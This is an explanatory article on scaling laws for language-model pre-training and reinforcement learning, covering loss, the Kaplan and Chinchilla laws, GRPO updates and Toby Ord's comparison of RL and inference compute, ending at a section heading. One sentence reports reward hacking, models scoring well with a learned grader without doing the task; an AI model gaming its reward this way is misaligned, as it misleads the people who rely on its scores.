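# Scaling laws for pre-training and for reinforcement learning after it, and whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities

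## How language models are pre-trained and then trained by reinforcement learning

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources spent on training it. Researchers fit the formula to a set of smaller training runs and use it to forecast larger ones. They do this for two stages of training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. The formulas for the two stages have different shapes, and researchers disagree about what RL does to the abilities a model gained in pre-training.

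### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pre-training uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token.

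The standard measure of success is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Shown the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" some probability of coming next, and every other token in the text likewise gets a probability based on what precedes it. The loss is the mean of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

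loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all T tokens, of ln P(token | the tokens before it)

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.1 it adds 2.30, and at 1 it adds nothing, so a lower loss is better. Researchers compute the loss on text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. The loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, equivalent to an even guess between two tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pre-training as training a compressor, which is mathematically the same as a predictor.

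One company's loss is hard to compare with another's. Models that split text into tokens differently, or are tested on different text, get different losses, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also writes for Anthropic that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not depend on the RL stage at all. Studies of RL therefore need to plot a different measure, usually the share of test problems a model gets right.

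### Compute and logarithmic axes

The horizontal axis is usually compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, gives the usual estimate for pre-training:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

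Compute budgets in a single study can differ by a factor of a thousand. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on records of human chess games at eleven budgets, from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On an ordinary axis, the smallest run would sit a thousandth of the way along, with most of the others crowded near it. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor, which spreads the runs out. Some common relations also become straight lines, such as a power law when both axes are logarithmic. These lines are easy to misread because they don't show equal progress for equal additions of compute. If one step along the axis is a factor of ten, each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

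### The usual order of stages

Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly just continues text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that pre-training does not ensure that the model follows a user's instructions. Developers usually address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token. RL comes after that. All training after pre-training is called post-training.

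Pipelines vary in practice. The chess study kept the standard order, training on games first, then on worked examples of reasoning about positions, and then with RL on puzzles. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate RL runs on two fine-tuned versions of one model, one meant for direct answers and the other for extended reasoning. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning and applied RL directly to its base model, on the hypothesis that human-written reasoning might limit what the model would explore (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, did very well on mathematics and code but wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand example conversations, ran RL, fine-tuned again on a mixture that included selected outputs, and finished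 with another round of RL. R1-Zero shows the effect of RL more clearly than R1 does, because it differs from its base model only in having been trained with RL.

In practice, no one skips pre-training, because a model with random parameters would produce gibberish and almost never earn a reward. So the real issue, as Shen and colleagues put it, is how good the starting model has to be.

### One reinforcement learning update

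The most relevant kind of RL here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the code written for a programming problem against test cases. DeepSeek-AI chose such rules over a neural network trained to grade answers because, in large-scale RL, models find ways to score well with a learned grader without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. RLVR only works for tasks whose answers a program can check.

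Most published work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a close variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to go. GRPO gets that estimate from the model's other attempts at the same question. An update goes like this:

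1. The model generates a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, at one question. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. R1-Zero's training used 16 rollouts per question and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The checking program gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its siblings.
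4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, more strongly the larger the advantage.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two pushes up and the six pushes down add to zero. With rewards of 0 and 1 the advantages depend only on the fraction of the group that succeeded:

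| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard question gets a strong push, and so does a lone failure on an easy one.

In this basic form, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes pointless steps more probable when they appear in a correct solution, and sound steps less probable when a mistake in the last line makes the answer wrong. These errors average out only over many rollouts. Each update in R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts on 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

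GRPO also limits how much training changes the model in two ways. The first, clipping, limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that under the common limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 effectively has no upper limit. Unlikely tokens, where any new behavior would have to start, therefore gain probability slowly, so *DAPO* raises the upper limit. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *DAPO* drops this penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

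### When every rollout fails

If all 8 rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the question contributes nothing to the update. (The formula itself gives 0/0, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0.) The same happens when all 8 rollouts are correct, because every reward again equals the mean.

For hard questions this is the normal case. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 8 attempts with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. With 16 attempts the figure is 85%, and with 64 it is still 53%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the average number of rollouts needed to get at least one success and one failure, for a success rate p:

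expected rollouts = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

That comes to 3 attempts at a success rate of one half, about 100 at 1%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. If the success rate is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

*DAPO* discards the uniform groups and keeps sampling questions until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this step raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong US high-school students, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any one of its changes. It is less clear whether the step saves compute. *DAPO* reports reaching the same score sooner with it, and argues that the extra sampling need not slow training because generation time depends mainly on the slowest rollouts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that the step lowers training efficiency, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that published step counts omit the discarded samples, so the true number of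 sampling steps can be five times as high. Plotting results against updates rather than compute can therefore understate how much compute RL uses.

Filtering also doesn't help the model learn to solve the hard questions. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it biases training toward problems of middling difficulty, and proposes spending more rollouts on the hard ones instead. This helps when success is rare, but if the model never solves a problem, RLVR in this form cannot learn from it directly, and any improvement on it must come from practice on other problems. The base model's success rates therefore determine which problems RL can learn from at first.

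### Training compute and inference compute

RL compute is the compute developers use once, during training, to generate rollouts, check them and update the model's parameters. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers a question, and it grows with the length of the answer and the number of attempts.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against RL compute in one chart and against the compute used to answer problems (inference compute) in another. Accuracy rose with compute in both charts, which had logarithmic horizontal axes. Inference compute can raise a score without further training. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers.

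The effects of RL compute and inference compute are hard to separate because RL changes how much a model writes. R1-Zero's reward did not favor long answers directly, but their average length grew steadily during training because longer reasoning more often led to a correct answer. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same run. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, after about 8,200 updates, accuracy and length both jumped. Part of the gain that seems to come from RL compute therefore comes from the extra inference compute that the trained model has learned to use. The gain is still real, since the base model used long reasoning much less effectively, but a chart with only RL compute on its horizontal axis cannot separate the two effects.

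RL also began as a small part of total training compute. Wolfe quotes an estimate that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. Increases of that size are easy while the starting amount is small, and they raise the question of how much another tenfold increase in pre-training or RL compute would improve a model, and whether the gains eventually stop.

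The other question is whether RL adds abilities or draws out ones that the base model already has. Raschka describes pre-training as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it, while Kaplan writes that RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Shen and colleagues point out that more of any additional budget should go to pre-training if RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, and to RL if it can discover new ones.

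## The power law of pre-training

Since 2020, researchers have had a formula for predicting how much a tenfold increase in pre-training compute will reduce a model's loss. Two versions, known as Kaplan and Chinchilla, became standard. The exact numbers in both are now out of date, but current work still builds on Chinchilla.

### Kaplan's law

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss L falls as a power law in compute C, provided that each budget goes to a model of the best size for it and data does not run short:

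L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

The constant C₀ depends on the token vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

The loss follows similar laws for parameters and data when either is the bottleneck. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cuts the loss by about 5%. The design of the network mattered much less. The ratio of its width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the top of the range they tested, but noted that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero, though their formula has no term for this.

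### The Chinchilla law and irreducible loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted the loss as a function of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. Both shrink toward zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor couldn't be certain what follows "I really like", because people finish that sentence in many ways. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, which is the average uncertainty about the next token that remains even when the true probabilities are known. E can't be measured directly, so it is estimated by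 fitting the equation, and its value depends on the text and how the model splits it into tokens.

The original constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions worse.

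| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

For a model of Chinchilla's size, the optimal ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 20 with the corrected ones. The lower figure agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

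### Dividing a fixed budget

DeepMind's model Gopher used about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Since C = 6 × N × D, that budget fixes the product N × D at 9.6 × 10²², and a developer can choose any pair of values that gives this product. The corrected constants give the following losses for three of them:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Penalty for finite parameters | Penalty for finite data | Loss |
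|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 960 | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.01 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 1.97 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 1.2 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.99 |

The lowest loss for this budget comes at about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Gopher was close to the bottom row, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could match the bottom row with a little over half the compute, even though the gap in loss is only 0.02.

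Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

When developers split every compute budget optimally, the reducible loss (L − E) is a power law in compute. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give its exponent as αβ/(α + β), or 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Starting from Gopher's budget, that increase would reduce the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.104 and the total loss from 1.97 to 1.92, a cut of less than 3% in the total. Under Kaplan's law, the total would fall by 11%. Starting from a budget suited to a 1-billion-parameter model, the Chinchilla formula gives a cut of about 9%. The two laws therefore roughly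 agree at the scale of Kaplan's experiments but diverge above it, as the irreducible loss E makes up a growing share of the total.

They also differ on how to divide compute between model size and data. Under Kaplan's law, the best use of ten times the compute is a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, while under Chinchilla's it is about 3.2 times as much of both. Pearce and Song attribute most of the conflict to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of their count. These parameters turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a very small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with these parameters left out and with small models, they got close to Kaplan's answer. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large each training update is, but it mattered less in Pearce and Song's small experiments.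 *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result by copying its batch size, its schedule and a similar parameter count, so the conflict may have more than one cause.

### What current work uses

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15%. Refitting the law under three readings of those counts gave about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

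But the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a small model for much longer than the rule suggests. The smallest OLMo, an open model, has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 3,000 per parameter.

Recent studies keep the Chinchilla form and add terms to it. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds terms for sparsity, the share of parameters left unused. The original law assumes that every token is new. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends it to cases where text is scarce by converting repeated or otherwise derived tokens into an equivalent, smaller number of new ones.

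### Why researchers trust the law

No theory yet determines these constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. The evidence for the law is the range over which it holds and the forecasts made with it. Kaplan and colleagues found that their compute law held over a 100-million-fold range of compute.

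Forecasting is a harder test than fitting past runs, because a flexible curve can fit almost any set of them. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law to 221 of the Chinchilla runs, all with at most 4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of the larger ones with an average error of 1.3%. The mixture-of-experts law had errors under 0.5% on the largest models, which the researchers had kept out of the fit. Forecasting is the law's main use for developers, because it lets them use cheap runs to choose the design of a run that is too expensive to repeat.

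When most of the loss is irreducible, though, an error of 1% in the total is a much larger share of the reducible part. At Gopher's budget, 1% of the total is 0.02, which is about an eighth of the reducible part and as large as the gap between the Gopher and Chinchilla designs. Forecasts also depend on estimating the irreducible loss correctly. In another test in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, a power law with no irreducible term predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that any error in the fitted exponent affects the forecast more as the target gets further from the pilot runs, and that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend within their runs, which suggested that the best model for a very large budget might be smaller than their law implied.

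### Why loss does not predict skill

Most of the tokens that count toward the loss are unrelated to any given skill, so a model can have a lower loss and still be worse at that skill. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. It did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Some apparent jumps in ability are products of the scoring rule. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability 0.7, it solves the problem 0.08% of the time. At 0.9 it succeeds 12% of the time, at 0.95 it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 0.99 it succeeds 82% of the time. The loss per step falls smoothly, from 0.36 to 0.11, 0.05 and 0.01, while the score stays near zero, then climbs steeply until it has little room left to rise. Researchers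 disagree about whether all such jumps are products of the scoring rule, since some find that a skill becomes predictable only once the loss has fallen below a threshold.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, even though these tests have no long chain of steps. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined how these scores are calculated for five families of models on twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then divides that probability by the total for all the listed answers, and finally marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between log probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.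 After the division, the correlation with compute was that high for only 40% of questions, and marking answers right or wrong lowered the percentage further.

The division makes the score hard to forecast because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of one wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.05. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how probability shifts among the wrong answers, which the scaling law for loss doesn't predict.

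Developers have usually worked around this in two stages, by predicting the loss (or the probability of correct answers) from compute and then the score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors in the two stages compound, and fit the score directly. Their formula for accuracy Q, after an adjustment for lucky guesses, is

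−ln Q = A / C^α

with a different A and α for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q, which amounts to taking the square root of the accuracy. A model at 6% would go to 25%, then 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. The gains per factor of ten are 19, 25, 21, 13 and 8 points, so this curve too is S-shaped, and its middle could easily pass for a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

For the study, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters. When they fitted the formula to the smaller budgets and predicted scores at budgets up to 6.7 times as large, the average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics problems. This is good evidence that benchmark scores are more predictable than their reputation suggests, at least for models that share a recipe and a mixture of data.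 It is weaker evidence about sudden jumps, because the researchers fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the method can't predict scores on a task where every small model is still guessing. They also cite OpenAI's earlier success in forecasting GPT-4's average performance on a set of coding problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute, although individual problems did not always follow the trend.

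### How better algorithms shift the curve

Each fitted curve belongs to one recipe, meaning one architecture, training method and kind of data. When researchers improve the recipe, a model reaches the same loss with less compute, and the whole curve moves to the left. The simplest way to write this is to multiply compute by an efficiency factor g:

L − E = K × (g × C)^−0.178

Here K is a constant. If a laboratory quadruples its compute in a year and keeps the same training recipe, its reducible loss falls by 22%. If its algorithms also become three times as efficient, the effect is the same as using 12 times the compute, and the reducible loss falls by 36%. Someone who knew only about the increase in compute would conclude that the power law no longer held.

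Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pre-training gains were roughly threefold per year between 2012 and 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). More recent estimates are higher but measure something broader. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's analysis estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall for 2023 to 2025, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Both use benchmark results rather than loss, and MIRI's figure includes gains from post-training, so neither shows how far the pre-training curve has moved.

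A single efficiency factor is also a simplification, because many improvements help more at larger scale, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, switching to a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Such an improvement makes the curve steeper as well as moving it, and a test on small models would understate its value.

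A chart of loss against time can therefore bend even when the power law holds for each recipe. Pachocki and Kaplan published such charts for OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute, better algorithms and different data could each contribute to such a bend, and the power law alone cannot separate their effects.

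## Log-linear gains and what they cost

In OpenAI's early charts of its reasoning models, test scores rose along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. This is a log-linear relation:

score = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here C is RL compute, a sets the starting level, and b is the number of points gained each time compute grows tenfold. Suppose b is 16 and a training run costing $100,000 gives a score of 30%. A $1 million run would then reach 46%, a $10 million run 62%, and a $100 million run 78%. The relation can't hold forever, because two more tenfold increases would take the score past 100%.

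### The o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI published two o1 charts in September 2024, one for RL compute and one for inference compute, and both show this roughly straight rise in AIME accuracy. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes and wrote only that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on pre-training.

A longer chart followed in April 2025, in the livestream that launched o3. It covers o1's training over a thousandfold range of compute and o3's over a further tenfold, and the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88%. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little total training compute would do very poorly on AIME.

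OpenAI (2025) wrote in its o3 announcement that large-scale RL followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as GPT pre-training. OpenAI had also increased reasoning at inference time tenfold, so some of the last rise in the chart may come from longer answers. AIME can show little further improvement, because the smaller o4-mini already solved 99.5% of the 2025 problems with a Python interpreter.

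### Power laws that look like straight lines

Pre-training and RL both have diminishing returns. Wolfe points out that pre-training's power law flattens when plotted on ordinary axes, so each further improvement becomes exponentially harder. People often call pre-training a power law and RL "only logarithmic", which wrongly implies that only RL has diminishing returns.

When the exponent is small, the two formulas even have nearly the same shape. Take Kaplan's law, with its exponent of 0.05, and let r be the factor by which compute grows. The fraction of the loss that remains is

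r^−0.05 = e^(−0.05 × ln r) ≈ 1 − 0.05 × ln r

The last step replaces e^−x with 1 − x, which is close when x is small, and gives a log-linear relation. For a hundredfold increase, ln r is 4.605 and x is 0.230. The fraction of the loss that remains is e^−0.230, or 0.794, under the power law and 1 − 0.230, or 0.770, under the straight-line approximation.

| Growth in compute | Loss remaining, power law | Loss remaining, straight line |
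|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| 100 times | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| 1,000 times | 0.708 | 0.655 |
| 10,000 times | 0.631 | 0.539 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.501 | 0.309 |

The line falls too low because it keeps the curve's initial slope. It reaches zero at about 485 million times the compute, where the power law still leaves 37% of the loss. Over a short range, though, a line drawn through the data fits much better than the one in the table. A line joining the two ends of the hundredfold range gives 0.897 at the tenfold mark, while the curve gives 0.891, a difference few experiments could detect.

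Chinchilla's reducible loss has an exponent of 0.178, which gives a more visible bend when loss is plotted against the logarithm of compute, but most of the total loss is irreducible. Over a hundredfold range of compute starting at Gopher's budget, the curve differs from a straight line between its endpoints by only 0.009 in the middle, on a loss of about 1.9.

The contrast is also between loss in pre-training and accuracy in reinforcement learning. Pre-training gains can look log-linear too when measured by benchmark score. For example, Krajewski and colleagues' curve is a power law in −ln Q, where Q is accuracy, and its middle section looks log-linear.

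RL scores that look log-linear can fit a power law equally well. On the RL chart, o1's score rose from about 33% to 66% as training compute increased a hundredfold. Halfway between those readings on the log scale, a straight line gives 49.5%, and a power law in −ln Q, where Q is the score as a fraction, gives 50.7%. These values are too close to tell apart on the chart, but after another hundredfold increase in compute, the line would reach 99% and the power law 86%.

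Logarithmic gains from RL therefore don't show that it scales worse than pre-training. Epoch AI took OpenAI's charts, and a roughly log-linear rise in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, as a sign that the two scale similarly, at least for mathematics and code. To show that RL scales worse, one would have to compare the slopes and the cost of each further tenfold increase in compute.

### Ord's comparison of slopes

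Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes that case in his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). Both o1 charts cover a factor of about 100 in compute, which a later version with labelled axes confirms. Over that range, more inference compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. By this reckoning, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score only about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

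These multiples are rough. A rise of 33 points over two factors of ten in compute is 16.5 points per factor, and at that rate a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. The o3 chart shows a rise of 62 points over four factors of ten, which gives about 7,400 times for the same gain. Ord rounds both to 10,000. Small errors in reading the slope change the multiple this much because the slope is in the exponent.

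Accuracy is also bounded, and Ord interprets the straight lines as the middle of larger S-curves. If so, a slope in percentage points depends partly on where along the curve someone measures it. Converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and corrects for much of this. The RL slope is then 0.49 times the inference slope on the o1 charts, and 0.55 times if the RL slope comes from the o3 chart. The ratio stays near one half after this correction, but extending the lines beyond the charts is no safer. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes the standard RL curve as a quick rise followed by slow saturation.

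A bigger weakness is the limited data, since the RL curves come from one company and one kind of exam. The inference slope has more support. Ord finds about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, but he notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different, often worse, slope.

Ord checks the rule for RL indirectly. OpenAI's o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, which is what the exchange rate predicts for ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 has the same advantage over o3 on a software engineering benchmark and a benchmark of science questions. But the GPT-5 result supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, which Ord infers from the pattern itself. Each new model may also have had a better base model or training recipe, and either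 could produce the same reduction in tokens.

### How RL makes inference compute useful

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *How well does RL scale* disputed that a developer could substitute RL and inference compute for each other, as an exchange rate between them suggests. For any given model, extra inference compute eventually stops helping, and the commenter argued that RL raises the level at which this happens. At Ord's rate, 100 times the inference compute should make up for 10,000 times less RL. The commenter asked whether xAI could really match its model Grok 4 by giving the purely pre-trained version 100 times as much inference compute.

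*T1* (2025) provides evidence for this objection from an open model, Qwen2.5-32B. It tested the model on AIME 2024 at several stages of RL and with several limits on answer length. The more RL the model had received, the more it gained from a higher limit. The value of inference compute therefore depends on how much RL came before, so there is no single exchange rate between the two.

Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, which was already part of his argument. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that he thinks Anthropic probably built from it. With reasoning of equal length, Sonnet 3.7 did only somewhat better. Most of its gain came from using about 30 times as many tokens productively. A developer pays for that longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

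The remaining disagreement was mostly about economics. Ord calculated that if a new generation of models needed 1,000 times the inference compute, a consumer now paying about $1 a day would have to pay about $1,000. He thought $10 was near the limit for most people. The commenter expected customers to pay much more, because RL would let models finish longer and more valuable tasks.

### The millionfold estimate

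Ord compares RL with pre-training using the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the model before. He cites two estimates, one from board-game experiments and one from Epoch AI, that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching one of these jumps through RL would take about 1,000², or a million, times as much RL compute.

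This is the weakest step in the argument, and he presents it as an educated guess. Both estimates, from 2021 and 2023, predate o1, so they describe systems that had not learned to reason at length through RL. If 100 times the inference compute could match 100 times the training compute, the million would fall to 10,000. The calculation also applies the exchange rate over a thousandfold range of inference compute, although the rate comes from charts that cover only a hundredfold range.

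Ord connected the poor scaling to how little information RL gets from each unit of compute, less than a ten-thousandth of what pre-training gets. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter whom he addressed as Jacob replied that a constant inefficiency can't make a log-linear relation less steep. If RL wasted all but a ten-thousandth of its compute, the score would be

a + b × log₁₀(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀ C

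The whole line drops by 4b points, but a tenfold increase in compute still adds b. Inefficiency can explain a shallower slope only if it gets worse as training goes on.

Ord accepted the correction and suggested how that could happen. DeepSeek's answers grew steadily during RL, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows as the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, so a gain that is log-linear in steps has half the slope when plotted against compute. Jacob agreed with the calculation and noted that developers could limit the effect by controlling rollout length.

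Jacob also expected better data to help. RL compute had been cheap to increase, so developers had expanded it faster than their supply of training tasks, and a model that trains too long on the same tasks learns less that carries over to a benchmark. Jacob expected RL's slope to move closer to pre-training's once spending on tasks caught up. Jacob guessed that matching a given factor of pre-training compute would take that factor to the power of 1.5 to 2 in RL compute, whereas Ord's estimate implies a power of 3. Matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute instead of a million times. Neither figure comes from an experiment, but the gap between them shows how much the conclusion depends on a small change in slope.

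### When RL costs as much as pre-training

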